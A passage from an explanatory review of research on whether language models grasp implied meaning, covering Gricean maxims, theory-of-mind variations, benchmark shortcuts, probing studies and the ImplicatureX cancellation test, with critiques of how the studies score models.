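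Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the program with a single prompt asking the same model to choose an option. They used 24 new stories, each with five possible replies, and PragMega's 20 Maxims stories. They also ran three variants of the program. The first replaced the maxims with more intuitive assumptions. The second replaced them with nonsensical ones, for example that the reply is relevant to building a house or is a natural reaction to being threatened with a fork. The third skipped the assumptions and went straight to the guesses.

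They report the results as changes in the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Doubling the odds would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 75%. The table converts their estimates into multiples of the single prompt's odds, so a figure below 1 means the program did worse.

| Assumptions | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | All three models |
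|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Intuitive | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Nonsensical | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| None | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The version using the maxims did best overall, and its lead over each variant was larger than chance would explain. But most of the improvement remained when the program used no assumptions, so it must come mainly from guessing the meaning before looking at the options. The combined figures also give more weight to GPT-3.5, which the researchers ran twice as often as the other models. Llama did best without assumptions, although the difference from the Gricean version could be chance.

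GPT-4o gained nothing from the program, but Sato and colleagues found that a summary of Grice raised its score on nearly the same Maxims stories, possibly because their prompt let the model consider the maxims, the story and the options together. The program has to choose one broken maxim before it makes a guess, and if it chooses the wrong one, its guesses are based on that mistake.

### A poor judge and a good guesser

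Such mistakes were common. To check the first module, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 91 people whether replies broke particular assumptions, and they usually said no. GPT-3.5 found nearly every maxim broken, even in plain replies such as "Alex performed really well", which the module cleared less than 10% of the time. The second module could have corrected this by choosing the right breach from a long list. It usually chose Quantity correctly when a reply gave too much or too little information, but its choices for irrelevant and oddly worded replies were often unexpected.

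The people were right to say no most of the time, since each reply was meant to break only one or two of the nine assumptions. More surprisingly, the pattern of their answers did not clearly differ between kinds of reply. Yet when 285 people chose among the four meanings, they favoured the intended one for every kind of reply. People could evidently find what Betsy meant without being able to say reliably which assumption she had broken.

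A follower of Grice could explain this by saying that someone who has understood "Alex sang a song" as a verdict on the performance may feel that Betsy did answer the question, and so deny that she said too little. In Grice's account, too, the hearer ends up treating the speaker as cooperative. The survey asked people to judge the reply as a whole, so it can't show whether they noticed something odd before they understood the reply.

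The module that guessed at meanings did better. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 108 people rate GPT-3.5's guesses on a scale from 0 to 100, alongside the intended meaning and a wrong option that the researchers had written. Overall, the guesses scored about 11 points higher than the wrong options and did not differ reliably from the intended meanings. (One sentence in the main text has people rating the guesses *below* the wrong options, but the detailed results in the appendix show the opposite.)

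This average overstates how well the guesses did on the replies that matter here. For plain replies, the guesses beat the wrong option by 59 points because that option was false. For the other replies, the wrong option was the literal reading, which was still true. The guesses beat it by 8 points for oddly worded replies and by 7 for irrelevant ones, though the 7-point gap could be due to chance. For wordy replies, people preferred the literal reading by 12 points. The ratings are also rough, since 83% of the participants failed an attention check, though the pattern was similar when they were excluded.

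Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that a program may need only a module that reliably proposes meanings, without having to check the maxims.

### Does the breach or the meaning come first?

More of the evidence suggests that a model first makes a good guess at the meaning, and that the maxims only describe afterwards what was odd about the reply rather than guiding the model to the meaning. The program did better than a single prompt even with nonsensical assumptions, and relevance theory helped several models about as much as Grice's theory did. But the maxims did add something for GPT-3.5, so they sometimes do more than describe the reply.

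*Is the Pope Catholic?* by Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024; not the paper by Kim and colleagues) tested how five open models replied to remarks from PragMega. GPT-4 judged whether each reply suited the speaker's real meaning or the literal one. The models did worst on flouted maxims, where they scored below chance. Telling a model what kind of non-literal language the speaker was using, such as irony, helped only slightly. Mistral-Instruct reached 60% when it had to spell out the speaker's intention itself, and 75% when the researchers supplied both the intention and the kind of language. Supplying the intention was bound to help, since it reveals most of the answer. The small benefit from naming the kind of language suggests that these models had more trouble finding the meaning than recognising the device.

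Models can also learn to look for the meaning without checking maxims. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. The training raised the PragMega score of Qwen3-8B from 73.4% to 80.5% and that of Qwen3-14B from 81.7% to 85.8%. Horn's Q principle and the Rational Speech Act model likewise compare a remark with others the speaker could have made.

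Much of this gain came from practice at interpreting indirect language in general. The same training with a generic instruction to reason about the speaker's meaning brought the two models to 77.5% and 84.6%. The comparison with other possible remarks therefore added 3 points for one model and about 1 for the other. After training, Qwen3 made about half as many errors from taking remarks literally, but no fewer from reading things into them that the story didn't support.

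If a guess comes first, further reasoning can change it, sometimes for the worse. Kou and colleagues interrupted models partway through their written reasoning and made them answer immediately. With sentences such as "Some boys play", Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning and 52% after the first 128 tokens, but only 1% after it had finished reasoning. In about two-thirds of its attempts, it gave the ordinary reading at some early point and the strictly logical one at the end. Kou and colleagues warn that forcing an early answer interferes with the reasoning and doesn't directly reveal what the model has inferred.

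"Some boys play" breaks no maxim, so the result may not carry over to flouting. But the method could test the two readings directly if a model were interrupted while working on the latte question. If the model already chose Jane's wish to avoid the subject before writing anything about relevance, the maxim could not have led it to that answer. If it chose that option only after noting that her reply was irrelevant, Grice's order of steps would have some support.

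## Can a model pick the right answer without working out the intention?

If a model writes nothing about relevance before choosing the option that Jane wants to avoid the subject, it might have understood her at once, or it might have reached that option without considering what she wanted. Both count as correct in a multiple-choice score, so the test itself has to rule out ways of reaching the answer that don't depend on her intention.

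### Five shortcuts

Weak wrong options make an item easy to solve by elimination. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* has an item in which Betsy's reply about a talent show is "Alex sang a song". The options are that the performance was dull, that Alex sang a song, that Betsy likes talent shows, and that she is in love with Alex. The second only repeats her reply, and the last two have nothing to do with how Alex performed. A responder can reject all three without asking why Betsy said so little.

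Models can often do well when they see only the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw no question did better than always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 comparisons. Their best score was 58.5%, on the only test in which people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones. In *BenchMarker* (2026), models scored much higher on questions they could also answer from the options alone. When Ruis and colleagues ran a similar check on their yes-or-no exchanges, models that saw only the question did little better than guessing, but GPT-4 got 65% right from the reply alone. Some replies are clear without the question, so this isn't always a shortcut.

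A model can also sometimes find the answer from the story alone. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a PragMega item in which John, a teacher, tells the principal about a new student who did poorly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." A model that ignored his remark could still choose the correct option, that the student is not very clever, because it fits her exam result. Mistral-7B-Instruct evidently didn't do this, since it gave the literal option, that she is smart, a probability of 99%.

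Some phrases have a stock meaning. "Is the Pope Catholic?" means "obviously" in almost any conversation, so a model can learn it as an idiom without knowing anything about the speaker. Such a model would misread a child who asked the question while revising for a religious studies test. *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (2022) found that models of the time tended to choose whichever interpretation was more plausible on its own. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the answer prior, which is the score a model gives each interpretation without seeing the phrase.

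A model may also have seen the test item before. The question about Jane's latte has been public since 2022. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names in their television items for this reason, but a model might still recognise the dialogue. Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did better than people on tests of irony, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that GPT-4 had memorised tests of this kind.

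Finally, the question itself can be a hint. Asking why Jane responded as she did suggests that her response needs explaining, which makes "She thinks that it is the best latte in the town" look like a trap. A responder that rejects this option has three left. If it also dismisses the man who makes unbelievable lattes as far-fetched, it has at least an even chance of choosing correctly between the other two.

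### Metaphor and word overlap

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested whether models understand metaphor, which is one way of flouting Quality, or respond to surface features. The models read two sentences and judged whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies that she remembers everything. Another model, Command R+, then rewrote the metaphorical sentences literally. If metaphor were the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier.

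They were harder. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the seven models, on five collections of sentence pairs. The last two columns give the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence in a pair into the other, so a lower number means more overlap.

| Collection | Correct, metaphorical | Correct, literal | Changes, metaphorical | Changes, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
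| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |
| Average | 90.7% | 86.4% | | |

(The paper gives the averages as 92.1% and 85.9%, but the first matches its other figures only without Fig-QA, and the second only without Meta4XNLI.)

Rewriting reduced the overlap in every collection, and Qwen did best on the two collections with the highest overlap. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length matter more than metaphor, and that any apparent ability to understand metaphor comes from surface features, examples in the prompt and general knowledge of language.

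The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Meta4XNLI has by far the lowest overlap, partly because its sentences are about twice as long, yet Qwen scored 90.5% on it. Some paraphrases were also faulty. For example, Command R+ changed a fashion house's "muse" to a "model", so Qwen's answer that the woman had not been a muse was correct given the paraphrase but was marked wrong.

In other cases, overlap seems to have helped Qwen, probably by making the one difference that mattered easier to notice. Qwen correctly judged that "they felt it rising" doesn't imply "they felt the carpet rising". After Command R+ changed the first sentence to "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height", Qwen wrongly accepted the implication. A model that simply treated similar sentences as implying each other would have wrongly accepted the original pair instead. The study therefore shows that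 wording affects how well a model does, but it doesn't show that the model uses only wording.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Researchers had a similar dispute about theory of mind. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, and Michal Kosinski concluded from such results that language models could match nine-year-old children.

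In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered task details in ways that should have changed the answer, or at least removed the reason for it.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
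| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine correctly answers 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table and not learned to multiply. The failures weren't entirely consistent, though. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn when completing "She loves eating", but an accidental extra space in the story switched its answer to chocolate.

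*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) made more of these changes to test whether models use shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. GPT-4 got 97.5% right on standard stories in which someone moves an object to another container while the object's owner is away. When the containers were transparent, it got none right, although an older model got 67%.

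Shapira and colleagues offer one explanation that is close to Grice's ideas. Writers rarely mention details that don't matter, and developers train chatbots to be helpful, so a model may assume that the label is in the story for a reason. Some of the failures could then come from the model expecting the writer to be relevant.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the step that models were missing in a similar story about a transparent container. GPT-4 got 20% right, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" didn't help. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. When she instead recognised what the label said, the score was only 27%. GPT-4 had apparently failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows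 what it holds. The addition that raised the score to 90% comes close to stating the answer, but the result shows that GPT-4 could use the character's knowledge once told of it.

Newer models solve most of these variations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses 14 new stories based on Ullman's patterns, two for each of seven changes. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model did well on five of the changes. Across all 14 stories, the Claude model scored 71% with its built-in reasoning and 50% without it.

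The models nearly always failed the other two changes, where a returning character could see that an object had moved. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. In Ullman's original story, the character looks around the room when he returns. The new story doesn't seem to include this detail, so Claude's answer is defensible.

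Models can also do better than people on some false-belief tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which tests whether models can give others particular beliefs through planning and action, GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks and people on 55%. We can therefore infer little about current models from the early failures. Ullman's method is still useful for checking whether an answer changes when the facts behind it change.

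### The same reply in two stories

*Artifacts or Abduction* recommends pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. *Possible Stories* (2022), a test of common-sense reasoning, uses one set of options for several questions. Models that saw only the options did worse on it than on comparable tests. The same method can test whether a model works out the intention behind a reply or relies on the reply's form.

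The latte item can be turned into such a set. In each version below, Leslie and Jane are in a coffee shop, and Leslie saw Jane with a man the night before. Every version has the same options and asks what Jane wants Leslie to understand, a wording that doesn't suggest Jane has a hidden motive.

| Version | Leslie's question | Jane's reply | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | "Who was that man?" | "The latte is unbelievable here." | She would rather not talk about him |
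| Cooperative | "What's the coffee like?" | "The latte is unbelievable here." | The latte is very good |
| Reworded | "Who was that man?" | "Is that a new scarf?" | She would rather not talk about him |
| Misheard | "Who was that man?", but over the noise of the grinder Jane thinks Leslie asked about the coffee | "The latte is unbelievable here." | The latte is very good |

A responder that sees only the reply and the options can't tell the evasive version from the cooperative one. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, it will get at most one version right, so over many pairs it can score 50% on the items but 0% on the pairs. Guessing at random between the two plausible options would get a quarter of the pairs right. Shapira and colleagues recommend joint scoring of this kind, which credits a model only if it answers both questions correctly.

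A responder could still get this pair right from a surface feature such as similarity of topic, because the reply fits a question about coffee and doesn't fit one about a man. The misheard version has the same question and reply as the evasive one and changes only what Jane knows. The next table shows which pairs each kind of responder would get entirely right.

| Responder | Evasive and cooperative | Evasive and reworded | Evasive and misheard |
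|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply and the options | No | Possibly | No |
| Always chooses a hidden motive | No | Yes | No |
| Checks only whether the reply fits the question | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works out what Jane is trying to convey | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reworded version detects a responder that has memorised what the latte remark means. It is not enough by itself, because a responder that always interprets remarks as evasive will also pass. Rewording also needs care when the test involves the maxim of Manner, because the implicature then depends on the wording.

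Even the misheard version adds a cue, since a model could learn to choose the literal answer whenever a noisy machine is mentioned. Test writers would need to vary the reason for Jane's mistake. They should also expect a model that uses no shortcut to fail sometimes. If such a model gets 90% of the items right and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four versions right only 66% of the time.

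### Studies that use such pairs

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built pairs of this kind for irony. They added 25 ironic stories to PragMega's 25, then wrote a second version of each story in which the speaker means the remark literally. On the new stories, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48 when the speaker was being ironic and 0.95 when the speaker was sincere. The researchers didn't score the pairs jointly, but a model that answered with these probabilities would get both stories right in between 43% and 48% of pairs.

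The paper's own method treats irony as an explicit possibility, which the basic Rational Speech Act model can't do. The method raised the probability of the correct meaning above 0.8 in ironic stories, but its best version lowered that probability to 0.77 in literal ones. The model now overestimated the chance of irony, giving sincere remarks only a 55% chance of being literal. A test with only ironic stories would have shown the improvement but not the drop.

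These pairs don't catch a model that ignores the remark. If John's student fails her exam in one story and passes it in the other, the correct option matches her result both times. Changing what John knows would solve this. If he hasn't seen her result and has only enjoyed talking to her, he means that she is clever, even though she failed.

Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller used the same idea with people in a 2013 experiment that Scontras and colleagues describe. A speaker who has seen the whole plate and says that John ate some of the pizza implies that John didn't eat all of it. If the speaker has seen only part of the plate, the same sentence implies this less strongly, and people inferred it less often.

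Tests of false belief also change only what a character knows. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), GPT-3 got 74.5% of these items right and people got 82.7%. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) extended the comparison to 41 open models. Larger models were more sensitive to what the character believed, but people were considerably more sensitive, and no model's answers fully accounted for people's answers.

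In one story that de Haan and colleagues used, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't yet noticed the flour. The researchers counted this as a partial error, because nobody could miss such a mess. But it is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that considers what the speaker knows, since the remark would be sincere if the father hadn't seen the flour.

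*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) varied the speaker's reliability instead. Two of the three models adjusted their confidence to the speaker's reliability, but only when they had to infer something the speaker had left unsaid. We would expect this if they distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker leaves them to infer. None of these studies combines all the versions of the latte item, so we don't know how current models would do on the full set.

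### Looking for the intention inside the model

Researchers can also look for the speaker's intention in a model's internal activity. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used messages that end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version, the sender has just expressed pride in the work and wants recognition. In the other, the sender has asked for blunt criticism.

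Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sender's intention from the model's activity just before it replies, and tested it on messages whose wording it hadn't seen in training. The probe was right every time in all six models, while a classifier that used only the words was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. In versions of two of the models trained only to predict text, the probe was right 99% of the time.

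The sender states the intention in these messages, so the probe could be detecting only what is said. Kwon therefore tried messages that only hint at the intention. For example, a birthday present for the sender's mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, and a portfolio piece suggests that they want criticism. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone. It might have been distinguishing warm messages from neutral ones, so Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%, still above chance.

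A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Qwen2.5-3B uses the information, Kwon changed the model's activity along a direction that separates the two intentions. The share of replies that respected a wish for recognition rose from 65% to 98%, and none of 48 random changes of the same size had as large an effect on how often the model offered feedback. But when Kwon tested the contrast between wanting support and wanting help, random changes worked about as well.

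This is good evidence that models represent something about what a sender wants, and some evidence that this representation can affect their replies. It doesn't settle the question about flouting, because nobody in these messages breaks a maxim. A closer test would be to train a probe on the evasive and cooperative versions of many stories like Jane's, then check whether the probe still works when the speaker has misheard the question.

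### Can a model learn intentions from text?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent, and text supplies only the form. A model may read thousands of conversations in which someone changes the subject, but the text contains only the words, not the speaker's intention in changing it.

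In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a person's words contain evidence of what they want, which a model can use to predict what they will write next. Andreas claims only that models represent intentions in a "specific, narrow sense", and that these representations can affect what a model writes much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

Kwon's result for the models trained only on text supports Andreas, because their activity distinguished the two intentions. Bender and Koller could answer that Kwon supplied the intentions by telling the probe which messages expressed which one. The Qwen experiment partly meets this objection, because changing the model's activity changed its replies, but Qwen, unlike those models, had also had instruction tuning.

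Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained only to predict text. Today's chatbots also go through preference alignment, which uses human judgements that carry some information about what people want.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even what is said often depends on the speaker's intentions. When a babysitter calls a five-year-old "quite tall", for example, she intends to compare the child with other five-year-olds. If a model has no such intentions, its own sentences may lack meaning. But to interpret the babysitter, a model only needs to identify her intention, not have one of its own.

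People use shortcuts too. Most English speakers understand "Is the Pope Catholic?" without thinking about the speaker's beliefs, and Grice and Davis both allow for this in their accounts of how hearers find an implicature. So using a shortcut doesn't prove that a model fails to understand. It matters more whether the model abandons the shortcut when the situation shows that it doesn't apply. Researchers should give people the same pairs, because people will sometimes fail too.

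If models mainly use shortcuts, they should get many single items right but few complete sets like the latte one, and do worst when only Jane's knowledge changes. If Andreas is right, a good enough model should also get the misheard version right, and changing its internal representation of what Jane wants should change its answer.

Bender and Koller's argument doesn't imply a particular score, because the stories are text too, and a model could learn which kinds of story go with which answers. On their view, this should fail in situations unlike any in the training text, such as one where Jane's mistake has a reason no writer has used before. If a model still answered correctly, it would be hard to attribute its success to a memorised pattern, though Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood.

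## Does a model give up an implied meaning when the speaker takes it back?

Suppose Leslie asks Jane a question, Jane replies by praising the latte, and Leslie concludes that Jane is avoiding the subject. If Jane then adds, "Sorry, did you ask me something? It's so loud in here," Leslie should drop that reading. If Jane instead adds, "They do good scones too," Leslie should keep it. A responder that has learned to treat such replies as evasions will keep the reading in both cases, and one that becomes less certain whenever it reads another sentence will back away from it in both. A responder that follows what Jane is trying to convey has a reason to drop it only in the first case.

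Grice used cancellation, the withdrawal of an implicature, to classify meanings. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) turned cancellation into ImplicatureX, a test of hearers.

### 271 implicatures and their withdrawals

Each item in ImplicatureX has a remark, something the remark implies, and a later remark that withdraws or weakens the implication.

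| Kind | Items | Source | Remark | Implicature | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", not all | 46 | Recorded telephone calls | Some places "nail them for tax" | Not all places do | "I think they all do that now" |
| Written text | 31 | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Growers have developed Fuji strains that age as well as Granny apples | Fuji apples last as long as Granny apples | Flaws in the experiments now cast doubt on this |
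| Constructed conversation | 144 | Earlier tests, including PragMega | "I think C was looking for someone to do X", in reply to "Do you need help with anything?" | You can help by doing X for C | "Though they must be done by now" |
| Natural conversation | 50 | Recorded telephone calls | "We're close to the golf course" | The speaker plays golf near home | "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" |

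In the natural conversations, the callers themselves take back the implied meaning. Few of the examples flout a maxim, so the results concern implicature in general. The remark about C, for example, is as relevant to an offer of help as the passer-by's remark about the garage is to a stranded motorist.

Two linguists checked one batch of 53 items, including some deliberately bad ones. They agreed about 85% of the time on whether an implicature was plausible, and 86% on whether the withdrawal worked. Kappa was only 0.34 and 0.32, which the researchers attribute to the small number of bad items. Even so, at least one linguist called eleven of the implicatures implausible, and the two agreed on only three of those. One of them then checked the other five batches alone, so most of the items were checked by only one expert.

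Ninety crowd workers then rated how likely each implicature was, from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"). Five people rated each item without the withdrawal and five others with it. Because people use such scales differently, the researchers converted each rating into its distance above or below that person's average.

### Three scores for each model

The models read the same items and had to say whether the implied meaning was true or false. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues calculated three scores from the probability of "True", averaged over both orders of the options:

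- Recognition: P(True | remark) > P(False | remark)
- Cancellation: P(True | remark, withdrawal) < P(True | remark)
- Belief update: both conditions hold for the same item

The table applies these to the item about C, with invented probabilities that "You can help by doing X for C" is true.

| Before the withdrawal | After "Though they must be done by now" | Recognition | Cancellation | Belief update |
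|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | No | Yes | No |

A model gets full credit if its probability that C needs help falls from 0.80 to 0.78, although it still rates this as likely. A model whose probability falls from 0.40 to 0.05 fails the combined score despite the much larger drop, because it started below one half. The researchers present the three conditions as necessary for understanding but say they may not be sufficient. If the two probabilities for each item were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a model would pass recognition half the time, cancellation half the time, and both together about 38% of the time, because a probability that starts above one half is more likely to fall than to rise.

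### People and models on natural talk

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested 28 model set-ups from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT families, some with built-in reasoning switched on. The newest model was GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models now in use.

| | Recognition, constructed | Recognition, natural | Cancellation, natural | Belief update, constructed | Belief update, natural |
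|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 78% | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 81% | 44% | 36% | 76% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, without | 76% | 44% | 38% | 71% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 60% | 60% | 66% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 77% | 42% | 84% | 76% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 4B, without | 59% | 78% | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71% | 70% | 72% | 59% | 54% |

The study mainly compares people with the largest or newest model of each family. On natural conversation, the best of these models recognised 60% of the implicatures, against 78% for people. The best belief-update score among the models was 40%, against 72% for people. With only 50 natural items, the gap in recognition is at the limit of what chance could explain, but the gap in belief updates is beyond it.

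In the full results, however, Qwen 3 4B, a small model, recognised as many natural implicatures as people did, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest belief-update score of any model. These two are unlikely to understand telephone calls better than models many times their size. They probably lean towards answering "True", which is always the correct answer in the recognition test.

Some models matched or beat people on the other two kinds of item. Gemma 3 27B and people both recognised every "some" implicature. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 94% of the implicatures in written text, while people recognised 90%.

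### Right answers without the remark

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested how much the models' answers depended on their answer prior by removing the conversation and the remark and asking whether the interpretation alone was true. The table shows how often models answered "True" with and without the text.

| | "Some", with text | Without | Constructed, with text | Without | Natural, with text | Without |
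|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 100% | 77% | 88% | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 69% | 83% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 83% | 96% | 81% | 44% | 44% | 20% |

Several models got a perfect score on the "some" items without seeing what anyone had said. The researchers wonder whether models have memorised the step from "some" to "not all", but the models may not need that step. "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is a sensible guess about the world, because most things are true of some places and not of others. So a high recognition score on these items is not evidence that a model has interpreted the speaker.

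The control also explains Gemma 3 4B's good results on natural talk. The model accepted 92% of the interpretations without any text, so the conversations made it less likely to accept them. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the large models at recognising natural implicatures, also did slightly better without the conversation. It may have been right about different items in the two conditions, but its total score is not evidence that the conversation helped.

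By contrast, GPT-5.4 with reasoning accepted 37 percentage points more of the constructed implicatures when it could see the text than when it couldn't, and 24 points more of the natural ones. This is good evidence that it was using what the speaker said, even though it scored lower than Llama on natural talk.

Nobody tested people on the interpretations without the text. People might also guess many of them correctly, especially the "some" items, so we don't know how unusual the models' reliance on guessing is.

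Kou and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of how reasoning affects "some" and "or". With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to draw these implicatures 19 points more often when "Yes" was the answer that indicated the implicature. Much of this apparent improvement was a growing preference for "Yes". The model also said "Yes" 8 points more often when the speaker's sentence was removed, and when the researchers reworded the question so that "No" indicated the implicature, its score fell by 13 points.

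### Explicit denials

A model might miss a withdrawal because it is indirect. "Though they must be done by now" withdraws the suggestion to help C only if the hearer works out that someone who has finished no longer needs help. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues therefore replaced the withdrawals with explicit denials, such as "I'm not saying that you could help by doing X for C."

On natural conversation, this raised the cancellation score from 60% to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 84% to 88% for Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, and from 36% to 50% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers had taken 100% as the theoretical maximum. They suggest that models may have trouble with negation.

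However, a denial doesn't always withdraw an implicature. Burton-Roberts (2010), in *Cancellation and Intention*, takes an example from Wilson and Sperber in which Max asks Ann whether she ever speaks to Charles, and she replies, "I never speak to plagiarists." If she then adds that she isn't suggesting that Charles is a plagiarist, nobody will believe her. Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*, argues that this is because implicating something is an intentional act, and a speaker who doesn't intend to cancel an implicature doesn't cancel it by adding the usual words. A hearer who tracks Ann's intention should keep believing that she means Charles, but would then fail a test based on the cancellation formula.

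The denials in the conversational items are also weak, because someone who says "I'm not saying that you could help" leaves open whether you could. For the "some" items, the researchers instead had the speaker assert the opposite, as in "in fact all of them showed up", and the same three models scored between 96% and 98%. This makes a general problem with negation a less likely explanation.

### Ten answers from a closed model

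The scoring also explains some of GPT-5.4's low results. For open models, the researchers could read the exact probability of "True", so even a tiny fall counted. OpenAI's models don't provide that probability, so the researchers asked each question ten times, five in each order of the options, and used the share of "True" answers. A tie counted as a failure.

Suppose a withdrawal lowers a model's real probability of saying "True" from 0.98 to 0.90. An open model would pass every time. A closed model would pass only if it said "True" less often in the second set of ten answers than in the first, which has about a 58% chance of happening.

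A model that answers "False" all ten times before the withdrawal can't pass, because its score can't go any lower. This probably explains the results with explicit denials, where all four GPT set-ups scored between 48% and 50% on natural conversation. If they answered "False" every time for about half of the interpretations before the withdrawal, they couldn't have scored above about 50%. Their low cancellation scores on natural conversation are therefore poor evidence that withdrawals don't change their answers.

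### After an irrelevant remark

Another control replaced each withdrawal with an irrelevant one from a different item. For instance, after the remark about C, the speaker says, "Thankfully, I submitted before my laptop broke." A further control used remarks that support the implicature, such as "Maybe go over and ask them?"

On natural conversation, GPT-5.4 with reasoning kept its belief after an irrelevant remark in 96% of cases and became more confident after a supporting remark in 32%. It recognised the implicature and gave it up when the speaker took it back in 34% of cases, according to the paper's table, though the figure is 32% in the text. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

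This conclusion depends on scoring the two abilities differently. A model counts as keeping its belief if its probability stays on the same side of one half, even if it falls from 0.95 to 0.55. A model that rejected the implicature from the start also gets credit for continuing to reject it. Qwen 3 0.6B without reasoning answered "False" to every original item, so it scored 0% on recognition and 100% on keeping its beliefs. GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the natural implicatures, and those items could raise its 96% score but only lower its 34% score.

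The scoring also fails to catch a model whose probability drops from 0.80 to 0.60 after any extra sentence, which the irrelevant remark ought to expose. Such a model passes every test except the one with supporting remarks. A better score would require the probability to be lower after the withdrawal than after the irrelevant remark. The researchers could calculate this from the answers they already have.

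### A different scale for people

An implicature counted as recognised by people if its average rating was above the raters' own averages, and by a model if the model gave "True" a higher probability than "False". Half of the main items each person rated included a withdrawal, which pulled that person's average down. Someone who gave most withdrawn implicatures a 2 and most of the others a 5 would average about 3.5, so a rating of 4, the midpoint of the scale, would count as recognition.

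This penalizes models that give low probabilities overall. A model that gave the natural implicatures a probability of 0.4 before the withdrawal and 0.05 after it would score 0% on recognition, but it would score 100% if it were measured against its own average, as people were.

People had other advantages. They first practised on six examples, and had to try again if they rated an implicature as unlikely when the speaker hadn't taken it back, or as likely when the speaker had. The models got no examples. The human score for each item is also an average of about five people's ratings, which removes some individual mistakes. The direction of the gap between people and models on natural talk may well be right, but its size isn't reliable.

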